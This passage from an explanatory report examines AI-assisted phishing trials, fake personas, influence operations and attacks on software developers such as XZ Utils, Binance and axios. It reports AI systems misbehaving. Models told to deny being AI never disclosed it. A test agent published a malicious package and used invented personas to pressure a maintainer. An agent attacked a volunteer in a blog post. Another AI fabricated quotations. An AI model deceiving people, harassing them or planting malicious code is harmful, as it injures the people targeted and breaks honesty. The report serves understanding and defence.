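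That is the best evidence that an agent can beat professionals at getting clicks, but it has several problems. Part of the agent's job was to improve attacks that people had already written, and Hoxhunt doesn't report those separately from the ones the agent invented. Hoxhunt also doesn't explain in its article how it decided who received which email, or how many emails the red teams sent. If the two sets of emails went to different companies or arrived at different times of year, that alone could easily produce a gap of half a percentage point. Hoxhunt also has a commercial interest in the result, because the agent is part of the training product that it sells and that the article advertises.

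### Older volunteers

Most of these trials tested students or employees. In 2025, Reuters and Fred Heiding, who led the 101-person trial, tested AI-written phishing on older people in the United States. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, republished the Reuters report. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) gives the detailed counts.

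The participants were 108 unpaid volunteers who had agreed to take part in a behavioural study about emails. They were recruited through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. Reporters had used several chatbots to write dozens of phishing emails, then chose the nine that seemed most likely to work, which came from five of the chatbots. Each volunteer received one to three of these emails. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers (uncertainty interval 6% to 18%).

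Eight of the clicks were on emails written by Meta AI, three on emails by Grok and one on an email by Claude. Nobody clicked on the emails by ChatGPT or DeepSeek. These counts are weak evidence of which chatbot is the most dangerous, because the test used only a few hand-picked emails from each.

The trial had no control group either, so it can't show that AI-written emails fool older people more often than ordinary phishing does. Reuters reported that 5.8% of the test emails that customers of the security company Proofpoint sent to their employees succeeded. That figure isn't directly comparable with the trial's 11%, which is a share of people, most of whom received more than one email. The volunteers clicked on 12 of the 268 emails they received, or 4.5%, which is slightly lower than Proofpoint's figure.

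### The trials side by side

The intervals in this table come from the formula above. The table separates people in the Braunschweig trial with public information from those without it. It also includes Maroni's small trial with students in Milan, in which the two groups were not directly comparable.

| Trial | Recipients | Type of email | Clicks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | University volunteers | Generic | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
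| | | Same expert email for all | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| | | Personalised by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| | | Personalised by AI, checked by people | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Employees without public information | Generic | 112 of 3,106 | 3.6% | 3.0–4.3% |
| | Employees with public information | Generic | 32 of 547 | 5.9% | 4.2–8.1% |
| | | Personalised by AI | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
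| | | Personalised by a person | 24 of 99 | 24% | 17–34% |
| Maroni | Students | Generic | 1 of 27 | 4% | 1–18% |
| | | Personalised by AI | 8 of 28 | 29% | 15–47% |
| Hoxhunt, March 2025 | Customers' employees | By human red teams | Not given | 2.25% | Not known |
| | | By an AI agent | About 1,950 of 70,000 | 2.78% | 2.7–2.9% |
| Heiding and Lermen | Older volunteers | By AI, up to three each | 12 of 108 people | 11% | 6–18% |

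In each of the three trials that compared them, personalised AI emails got more clicks than generic ones. Results were mixed when AI was compared with skilled people. AI did about as well as a single human-written email for a whole group in the 101-person trial, slightly better than a company's professional team in the Hoxhunt trial, and much worse than one researcher's individual emails in the Braunschweig trial. Of these three trials, only Braunschweig's had a person and the models tailor emails to individuals from the same information, but its models were weak.

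### What the rates leave out

Spam filters stop many phishing emails before anyone sees them, so in the Braunschweig trial the university exempted the researchers' server from filtering. The exemption probably made little difference for these emails, because the university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 when the researchers tested it. A real campaign might still be detected before long. The researchers note that their emails reused a few sender names, which a filter could have flagged once somebody noticed the pattern.

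Heiding and colleagues had no such exemption. While they were preparing the trial, filters blocked some generic phishing emails but none of the AI-written ones. They wanted to measure how people react, so they removed the blocked emails from the study and toned down the wording of the control email until it got through. Their 12% is therefore the rate for generic phishing that reaches an inbox. The advantage of the AI emails could be larger than the trial suggests if blocked emails were also counted.

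None of the trials measured losses. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figures for how many clicks lead to a loss, so they estimated an attacker's profits using rates from online marketing, where 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale. At those rates, 54 clicks would produce zero to four victims. A click can also lead to a failed theft. One of the older volunteers who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, had given his card details to a real fraudster the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

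How much a higher click-through rate helps an attacker depends on how many people can give them what they want. Suppose that any employee's account will do and that recipients decide independently. If the attacker emails ten people, the chance of at least one click is 34% at a rate of 4% and 65% at a rate of 10%:

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34  and  1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

With 50 recipients, the chances of at least one click are 87% and more than 99%, so personalisation matters less. With one particular target, the attacker's chance of a click is the click rate. These trials mostly measured the response to a single email, whereas a real attacker could also write again or answer questions.

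Some of the biases may have lowered click rates, and others may have raised them. Czybik and colleagues argue that their warning lowered the click rate, citing an experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people who hadn't been warned clicked more. Heiding and Lermen suspect that their volunteers were unusually careful because they knew about the study and received several emails within a few days. The reporters probably raised the click rate by choosing the nine most convincing emails. In the 101-person trial, the invitation told people to expect tailored emails, which may have raised the rates in all four groups. It could also have favoured the emails by the experts and the AI, because those best matched what people had signed up for.

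### Consent and deception

Trials that send AI-written phishing to real people withhold some information from participants, because a researcher who tells people exactly which email is fake can't learn whether it would have fooled them. The trials differ in how much they withhold.

The 101 volunteers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. An ethics board at the main researchers' university agreed that the deception was necessary. Afterwards, the researchers explained the whole study to them and gave them advice on phishing and what to remove from the web. The researchers report that nobody complained. Harvard's ethics committee approved the trial with older people, who learned what had happened as soon as they clicked.

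In Braunschweig, individual employees did not consent and could not opt out, because the training was compulsory. Neither of the two institutions involved has an American-style ethics board, so the data protection officers of both, the university's administration and its elected staff council approved the study instead. The researchers argue that the study added little risk, since the employees would have received generic phishing emails anyway. That argument applies better to the emails than to the profiles, because ordinary phishing training doesn't involve searching the web for information about thousands of staff and summarising it with a language model. The researchers kept the profiles on their own secured servers and promised to delete them when the study ended.

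The researchers also had to choose between recording clicks anonymously and letting people withdraw their data afterwards, which would have required knowing whose clicks were whose. They recorded clicks without names because the staff council wanted to make sure that no one could be punished for clicking. They say that other studies should weigh the two protections for their own circumstances.

Reviewing AI-written emails before they are sent protects participants but makes an experiment a less faithful test of full automation. The team in Braunschweig read all the emails before sending them and removed four with inappropriate content, which they attributed to the models making things up. The fully automated group of the 101-person trial had no such check, so an offensive or distressing email could have reached a participant.

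Concerns like these have kept some researchers from running field trials at all. Francia and colleagues wanted to test emails that mention a real coworker and a shared project, but they surveyed workers instead of sending the emails. A field trial would have meant deceiving people at work in the name of someone they know, and neither that coworker nor the employer would have agreed to it.

### No click trials yet with the newest models

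The 101-person trial used models from 2024, and the Braunschweig researchers chose open models that could run on a single graphics card. The newest models in any of these trials date from 2025 and were used in Milan and in the Reuters test. No published trial appears to have counted clicks on emails written by a model released in 2026. Newer models may well research people more accurately and write better emails, but their effect on click-through rates is unknown, so the rates above can't simply be adjusted upwards to account for them. In the 101-person trial, human corrections to the AI's emails made no clear difference, which might mean that better writing would add little.

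Some research published in 2026 studied other channels. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,100 US adults about fraudulent phone calls. Participants heard recordings or read transcripts of five kinds of scam, with either an AI voice or a human caller. The overall compliance rate was 16.5%. It was highest for calls about a relative in distress, where up to 36% said they would or might do what the caller asked. Participants rated some AI voices about as persuasive as human ones. These are survey answers, so they can't be compared with the click-through rates. A real call puts people under more pressure to reply quickly, but it also gives them the chance to ask a question that the caller can't answer.

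## Fake personas that hold long conversations

Someone using a fake persona can answer questions, wait for weeks and ask for nothing harmful until the target trusts them, whereas a phishing email has to persuade its reader in a single message. A language model can now write most of the persona's messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) describes a small trial in which people trusted an AI agent more than human staff who followed the same general plan. But the fraudsters and propagandists that researchers have observed still mostly run their personas themselves and use AI for the writing. A persona also needs things that a model can't write, such as an account with a history.

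### What makes an invented person believable

Someone who doubts a stranger online can check whether the stranger's story stays consistent, whether they have a past, whether anyone else knows them and whether they will appear on camera. An agent helps an attacker pass some of these checks much more than others.

| What the target can check | What an agent makes cheaper | What stays costly |
|---|---|---|
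| Consistency | Remembering what the persona has told each person | Little, as long as the contact is in writing |
| Visible history | Writing posts, a CV or sample work | Time, or the price of an older account |
| People who vouch | Writing messages from other invented people | Contacts who really exist |
| Physical existence | Preparing answers for a call | Long live video, identity documents, a local address |

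Having to remember what each persona had said to whom used to limit how many personas one person could run. An agent can store summaries of earlier conversations and read them before replying. Its memory doesn't have to be perfect. The agent in the trial sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but participants readily accepted its excuses about being forgetful.

A visible history takes longer to build. An agent can write a year's worth of posts in minutes, but the website dates each post when it is published, so the attacker has to wait or obtain an older account. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a new recruit to a North Korean group whose first tasks included two to three weeks of building up accounts.

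Invented friends can vouch for a persona, but they convince only people who don't check the friends too. Some operations therefore use real people. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that OpenAI linked to a pro-Russian campaign, used real researchers' names. The operators filled the institute's site with enough material to look legitimate, then used social media to send people there, according to *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026). Another Russian operation hired people in Latin America to do research for a front organisation. They apparently didn't know who they were working for, so they could vouch for it honestly.

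Documents and video calls require money or labour from scammers, but they don't stop a determined group. People who had worked in scam operations told Gressel and colleagues that profiles were often set up with identities bought for $70 to $100 each. They also described brief video calls in which software replaced the caller's face. For a fraudster with one valuable target, $100 is a small expense, but a thousand personas would cost $70,000 to $100,000 in identities alone, far more than the text they exchange would cost.

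### Trust before the request

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which someone builds a close relationship with the victim over weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gangs in Southeast Asia run it on a large scale, often with trafficked workers. Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors who had been made to do the low-level work.

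In the early messages, workers ask about the target's job, family, daily routine and investment experience, and they drop people who seem poor or doubtful. The target supplies facts that the attacker would otherwise have to research. Wrong guesses also matter less in a conversation. An email that assumes a runner loves golf will probably fail, but a worker chatting with the target can ask about hobbies and then pretend to like running.

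Once the target trusts the persona, the workers pass the conversation to senior staff, who handle the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. Most of that work is scripted text, so a language model could in principle do it.

So far, scammers mostly use models as assistants. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the chat history. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes scammers using ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. None of the insiders reported an operation that had fully automated trust-building. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was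 still cheaper than paying for a model. Gangs also kept their best people for the final stage, since a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues ran a trial to test whether an agent could build trust on its own, using volunteers from a university and its wider network. Of the 32 people who enrolled, ten withdrew and 22 finished. They thought the study was about how people form relationships online.

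Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising. Both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. The agent remembered earlier days, paused before replying and sometimes restarted a chat that had gone quiet. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

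Participants trusted the agent more on a score that combined three standard questionnaires (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). Ratings of reliability were also higher for the agent, but chance could more easily explain that difference (p = 0.076). Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent. Several praised it as a good listener, and one said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

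The agent persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18%. With 22 people, that is about ten against four. The 95% intervals, from the same formula as for the click trials, are 27% to 65% and 7% to 39%. Because everyone had both partners, the fairest test looks only at people who installed one app and not the other. If the four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the agent's, the split is six to none, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time:

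2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03

If nobody installed both apps, the split is ten to four, and the chance rises to about 18%. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game while the agent recommended a productivity tool, and they gave different reasons for installing them, so some people may have preferred the productivity tool itself. The result for trust is therefore stronger than the result for compliance.

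The human partners were a weak comparison, as the researchers acknowledge, because they lacked a real scammer's months of practice and chatting was only part of their job. But the agent's main advantage would probably carry over to a real fraud. It could give every participant its full attention all day, while a worker in a scam compound handles dozens of chats at once.

Other features of the trial make it hard to apply the percentages to real life. Participants had to keep talking for a week, but most targets of a real scam can stop replying after the first message. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than investing savings. The researchers suggest that people outside a university might be easier to deceive, which is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

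When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which, a result the researchers attributed to hindsight. It may also be much easier to compare two partners, knowing that one is artificial, than to suspect a single friendly stranger. Either way, participants had explained away the clues. Asking the agent directly wouldn't have helped, because the researchers had instructed it to deny being an AI. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked each model five versions of the question, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI. Newer models may respond differently.

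### What simulated victims can and can't show

Trials with people are slow and limited by ethics. Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, instead had language models play both attacker and victim. They generated 1,350 conversations in which the attacker posed as a recruiter, a journalist or someone from a funding agency. In 900 of them, the attacker tried to get personal details, financial information or intellectual property. The victim model received a personality description, such as very agreeable or not at all conscientious.

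The researchers write the attacker's message at step i as

Aᵢ = F(Cᵢ₋₁, G)

where C is the conversation up to that point and G is the attacker's goal, made up of a pretended role and a hidden aim. For the 450 harmless conversations, they kept the role and removed the aim. The formula shows why such attacks are hard to detect. A real recruiter and a fake one may send the same messages for a long time, because the hidden aim affects the text only when the attacker starts to pursue it.

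Two people and a language model graded how far each attack had succeeded. Failed attacks were easier for detection software to recognise, because the attacker kept asking openly for the information. Attacks were hardest to detect when the attacker had won the victim's trust but not yet obtained the information. The best existing detector classified 68% of the conversations correctly. The researchers' own system reached 81%, but they gave it the victim's personality in advance, which a real messaging service usually wouldn't know.

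Gressel and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested content filters on AI-written dialogues. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, which contained threats and urgent demands. It flagged 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and innocent content triggered every one of those flags.

Kumarage and colleagues also found that agreeable and conscientious simulated victims gave away the most. This is much weaker evidence about real people, because a model told to be agreeable may simply reproduce how its training text describes agreeable people. The researchers cite psychological studies in support, but those studies conflict. They first mention studies that link low conscientiousness to careless behaviour online, then find that high conscientiousness is riskier and cite other studies that agree. Research that can support either result doesn't confirm that the simulation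 is realistic.

The simulated victims also had nothing to lose, and each conversation ran for a fixed number of turns, so they couldn't lose interest or leave to ask a colleague. The researchers warn that language models invent things and tend to go along with whoever they are talking to. Simulations like this are useful for testing detectors, but not for estimating how many people would fall for an attack.

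### North Korean workers with invented careers

Some personas have to last for months without making a suspicious request. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. The wages go to the North Korean government, and the FBI puts the total at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

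Before being hired, the workers used Claude to invent degrees, careers and past projects, prepare for interviews and get help during coding tests. But about 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. They needed Claude to write code, understand feedback and send professional messages to colleagues.

Anthropic concludes that these North Korean remote workers couldn't do their jobs without AI. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could send out, and Anthropic argues that AI has removed that limit. The workers' requests to Claude suggest that some of them lacked basic skills. But Anthropic sees only what people ask Claude, so skilled workers who rarely need help would hardly appear in its data. Its report therefore can't show what share of all North Korean remote workers depend on AI.

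These groups still need people to do interviews and places to keep company laptops. The recruit McKenzie describes had no technical skills. The group chose her for her spoken English, and within days she was in a live interview with the head of a client company while other members did the technical work. McKenzie concludes that an American with a staffing agency placed the group's workers with clients. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another group, which the security company Nisos infiltrated. That group used AI in interviews but also depended on a laptop farm, a place in the United States where employers' computers are kept so that the people controlling them from abroad appear to be in the country.

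The fraud extends beyond software jobs. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reports that the security company Huntress has found North Koreans applying for jobs in healthcare, sales and marketing, using stolen identities, forged documents and AI.

### Seven journalists who didn't exist

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed an operation that used personas to win over editors. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it "Bogus Bylines". The operators, whose accounts appeared to be in Iran, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches under the names of seven invented journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, most of them about the conflict between the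 United States and Iran.

The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI (2025) found similarly low engagement in an earlier Iranian operation, where typical posts by fake Latino accounts got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. The likely reason, which Ben Nimmo of OpenAI gave in a report by Michigan Public (2024), is that AI can produce more text and better translations but doesn't put that text in front of people in a way that seems credible.

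The articles avoided this problem because the outlets already had readers, and one had nearly two million followers on Facebook. Each accepted article also gave the persona a publication to cite in the next pitch. But follower and article counts don't show how many people read the articles or were persuaded by them. The outlets also varied in how much they checked submissions. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that one persona posted in a community section of the US site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without staff review. But the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors.

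Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years earlier. The method is old, and a person with good English could have run the same seven fake journalists without AI, only more slowly.

### Why several personas persuade more than one

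People reasonably give more weight to several strangers who agree than to one, as long as the strangers are independent. Suppose a software maintainer thinks that a proposed change is as likely to be useful as useless, and that genuine users are twice as likely to ask for a useful change as for a useless one. One request raises the odds that it's useful to 2 to 1, or 67%. Three independent requests raise them to 8 to 1, or 89%:

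2 × 2 × 2 = 8

If one actor wrote all three, the second and third add no information, but a maintainer who doesn't know this still ends up at 89%. Several personas also create social pressure. Someone who could easily refuse one stranger may wonder whether they are being difficult when several all seem to find the request reasonable.

Each extra fake supporter used to mean more work for an attacker, who had to give it a slightly different voice and have it reply at the right moment. An agent can write all of them. But the accounts are often new, since the attacker created them for the occasion. They also tend to appear around the same time and support the same request while showing little interest in anything else. The agent in the UK test likewise used several invented people to press for one change.

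None of these signs is proof. A link on a popular forum can bring many genuine newcomers to a project on the same afternoon, all asking for the same thing. Attackers can also hide some of the signs by creating accounts months ahead and spacing out their comments. Until recently this took a lot of dull work, such as writing harmless posts to make each account look like a real person's, but an agent can now do most of it. A long and busy history may therefore become weaker evidence that somebody is real. The shared request is harder to disguise, because the extra personas exist to support it.

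Investigators also look for less obvious connections. In one case, OpenAI found accounts from two apparently separate groups quoting the same post by an unrelated user. One of the accounts had also posted images that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but OpenAI judged that the shared images weren't enough to prove a link between the two operations. The target of a group of personas usually has less evidence, because only the company that hosts the accounts can compare the devices and internet addresses behind them.

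## Why software developers are targeted, and how

Developers attract patient attackers because other people run developers' code, often without reading it. An attacker who fools the right developer may reach every computer that installs the next version of a program, whereas fooling an accountant may bring in only one payment. Attackers have posed as colleagues, recruiters and company founders to fool developers. Nobody has shown that the attackers in the best-known cases used AI for the deception, but much of it was friendly correspondence, which an agent can now write.

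### What a developer's account gives an attacker

Developers build most programs partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain, and those packages rely on others. If a program uses ten packages and each uses five others, it depends on as many as 60, though its developers chose only ten. Developers download packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and many systems fetch new versions automatically.

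Someone who controls a maintainer's registry account can publish a malicious version under a name that users already trust. According to Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, a new release goes automatically to developers' machines, systems that build and test software, security scanners and packages that depend on it. In a cybersecurity test that Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026, a model published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it.

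Stealing a maintainer's account quickly gives an attacker all of the maintainer's powers, but the maintainer or other users may notice within hours. Getting a malicious change approved, or becoming a maintainer, takes longer but leaves no stolen account to discover. Attackers also target developers inside companies because they may hold credentials for customer data, payment systems or, at a cryptocurrency exchange, the money itself.

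### Why maintainers are easy to approach

Open-source work happens in public, so a stranger can see who decides what, when they work and how they respond to criticism. Each change normally comes with its author's name, an email address and the time it was made. The Milan system often failed to connect an email address to the right person, but maintainers on a code-hosting site have usually made that connection themselves.

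Many open-source projects have only one or two people who can approve a change, and they may be the only ones who read it closely. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that volunteers maintain the vast majority of open-source software, and that they were already struggling with the number of security reports before AI agents added to it. Someone who answers those reports after a day's work has good reason to welcome a stranger's offer of help.

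Open source also depends on trust between strangers. Projects usually judge contributors by their code, and many contributors use nicknames and never meet. A project that demanded identity documents would lose a lot of honest helpers. Without that demand, though, a fake persona avoids the check that is hardest to pass, proof that the person exists. Maintainers then have to rely on earlier contributions and the opinions of other users, and Gooding argues that an agent can produce and coordinate both.

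### XZ Utils: two years of helpful work

Nearly every Linux system includes XZ Utils, a small set of programs for compressing data. For years, a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained it more or less alone. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes to the project's mailing list.

In spring 2022, other names appeared on the mailing list. "Jigar Kumar" complained that changes waited too long and argued that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied in early June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". He added that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. About two weeks later, "Dennis Ens" mentioned Collin's mental health and suggested that he pass the project on. By early 2023, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and soon began publishing releases.

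The complaints looked like the ordinary impatience that maintainers of popular projects see all the time. Two years later, people who looked into the complainers found almost no other trace of them online, and many concluded that the complainers were sockpuppets. That evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has publicly identified the people behind any of the names.

In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of XZ with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many Linux servers. Jia Tan and other little-known accounts then urged Linux distributions, the projects that assemble Linux for users, to adopt it. Several had put it in their test versions by the time Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. While measuring the speed of a database, he noticed that logins on the test machine took about half a second longer than they should, and he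 traced the delay to XZ. He reported the backdoor on a public security mailing list on 29 March, five weeks after it was published and before it reached the stable systems that most servers run.

### Which parts an agent could take over

An agent could do most of the social engineering in the XZ case. Jia Tan had to keep submitting modest, correct changes, and coding is among the things agents do best. The complainers each needed only a few short emails, written in different voices. An agent could also search the mailing lists of thousands of projects for an overworked maintainer, which most people would find too tedious. Jia Tan was little more than a name on a mailing list, so the persona never needed live video or a local address, the things agents help with least.

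Time is harder to replace, but an attacker with agents could wait on many projects at once. Suppose that a patient persona has a 2% chance of becoming a maintainer. A single attempt is hardly worth two years of a skilled person's work, but 50 independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because once one project had exposed a persona, others would start looking for similar accounts.

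The XZ backdoor was also exceptionally well hidden, and a model that can fix bugs may not be able to hide one as well. The agent in the UK test tried and failed to win a maintainer's approval in a single run of 34.5 hours, far less time than Jia Tan spent.

### Fake recruiters and the Binance theft

The North Korean workers Anthropic describes pose as job applicants, but other attackers pose as employers. The employer disguise suits them well because job candidates expect strangers to contact them, ask about their past work and set a test. For a programmer, the test often means downloading and running somebody else's code. Candidates also want to make a good impression, so they may hesitate to question an instruction.

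Experts and officials have warned about this method for years, Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, says in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). The security company CertiK, quoted by Modern Consensus, says North Korean hackers get most of their first access through fake investors, fraudulent job interviews and malicious code repositories.

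On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it. Binance published its own account of the attack on 3 November.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a fake version of a well-known developer tool that attackers had placed in a search advertisement. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who else was on the team.

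In September, they approached a second engineer who was looking for a new job. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, describes how a supposed project director saw from the engineer's profile that they worked at Binance and wrote to them on a real recruitment site. An invented HR officer held the first interview and shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to build trust. The engineer also had a video call with the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. The interviewers then set a coding test containing malicious code, which the engineer downloaded to a work computer.

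On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to get into the computers of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft, without needing to deceive anybody else.

People disagree about how much AI mattered. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reports. His remark is about hacking in general and doesn't identify a step in this attack that depended on AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was the victim's own AI tool. The attackers also used a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials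 and an overly broad permission, all familiar techniques, and Segal said that "none of it required a model."

Segal is right that the attack didn't need AI, since people have run sham interviews for years without it. But the attackers may still have used it. A model could have written the recruiter's messages or helped invent the company, and the engineer would have had no way to tell. Segal notes that there is no public information about how elaborate the fake company was.

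Segal also points out that victims of a sham interview have a reason to keep quiet, because an employee who reports it has to admit to having looked for another job, perhaps on a company laptop. He doesn't claim that this happened at Binance. His main advice is to run a stranger's code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. That advice doesn't involve the system his company sells, which looks for suspicious activity in video calls.

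### The axios maintainer and the copied company

In March 2026, attackers used a similar approach against the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to exchange data over the web. Techzine reports that axios is downloaded more than 300 million times a week, though other counts are closer to 100 million. Techzine identifies the attackers as UNC1069, a North Korean group that has mostly targeted cryptocurrency companies.

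The maintainer, Jason Saayman, published an account of the attack. Solar Designer (2026), in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, copied parts of it to the mailing list where Freund had reported the XZ backdoor. About two weeks before the attack, someone contacted Saayman posing as a company's founder. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a workspace on Slack, a chat service for teams, with LinkedIn posts shared in its channels. Its members appeared to include the company's staff and several other open-source maintainers.

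Saayman then joined a video meeting on Microsoft Teams that a group of people seemed to attend. There he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item because he assumed it had to do with Teams, and it gave the attackers control of the computer. Saayman was wrong about who the people were and what the update was for, but he never approved the bad change to axios, which the attackers made using his account.

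On 31 March, the attackers published two malicious versions. Users noticed within about 40 minutes of the first one and filed reports, which the attackers deleted using Saayman's account. Another member of the project then warned the community and contacted npm, and the malicious versions were gone about three hours after the first appeared. At 300 million downloads a week, that is about 5 million downloads in three hours, but many would have been of older, harmless versions, so the malicious code probably reached far fewer computers. The attackers needed two weeks to gain access, compared with two years for Jia Tan, but they lost it within hours.

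It has not been established that AI was used in the axios attack. The suspicion that it was comes mainly from the attack's resemblance to earlier activity. Saayman wrote that it matched a campaign documented by Google. Google's security firm, Mandiant, had investigated an intrusion by the same group at a financial technology company, which Inman and Hernandez (2026) describe in *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering*. One victim reported seeing what looked like an AI-generated video of a cryptocurrency executive, but Mandiant did not confirm this from forensic evidence, according to VPN Central's *North Korea-linked UNC1069 uses fake Zoom and Teams meetings*. Google had also reported that the group used generative AI tools such as Gemini, according to The Hacker News (2026).

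The group therefore has experience with AI and could plausibly have used it against Saayman. But a copied likeness may be just a photograph, and the people in the meeting may have been real members of the group.

### Agents that already contribute to open source

By early 2026, AI agents were taking part in open-source projects under their own names. Several cases involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can run. The agents caused trouble for maintainers, but nobody has shown that the two best-known accounts tried to add malicious code to a project.

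Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February, an account called crabby-rathbun sent the project a pull request with a minor speed improvement. Willison (2026) writes that the pull request was clearly AI-generated and that Shambaugh closed it. The account responded with a link to a blog post attacking him. 404 Media quotes the post, in which the agent complained that Shambaugh had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of "gatekeeping".

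How independently the agent acted is uncertain. Willison took the post as a sign of its autonomy, but 404 Media calls it an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people were clearly behind much of the supposed AI activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The agent's owner could have asked for the post or written it. A second AI system then fabricated quotations from Shambaugh. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the news site Ars Technica published them in its coverage of the story and later admitted that they came from AI.

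The blog post pressured a volunteer who had refused a change, much as the complaints on the XZ mailing list pressured Collin. But the post presented its author as an AI and stated the author's grievance openly. A maintainer can find that unpleasant, and even threatening, without having been deceived.

A friendlier approach came from the other account, "Kai Gritun", which emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database. The sender claimed to be an autonomous AI agent with at least six accepted changes to OpenClaw and wanted to contribute to important projects. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports a warning from Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, that such "reputation farming" could prepare the way for supply-chain attacks. The term means collecting accepted contributions until other projects trust the account.

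Honest newcomers build a reputation the same way Jia Tan did. Socket warned about what such an account could do later, which isn't evidence that Kai Gritun planned an attack. Socket also has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells protection against malicious packages. Kai Gritun told Lawson that it was an AI, which someone running a fake persona would normally hide.

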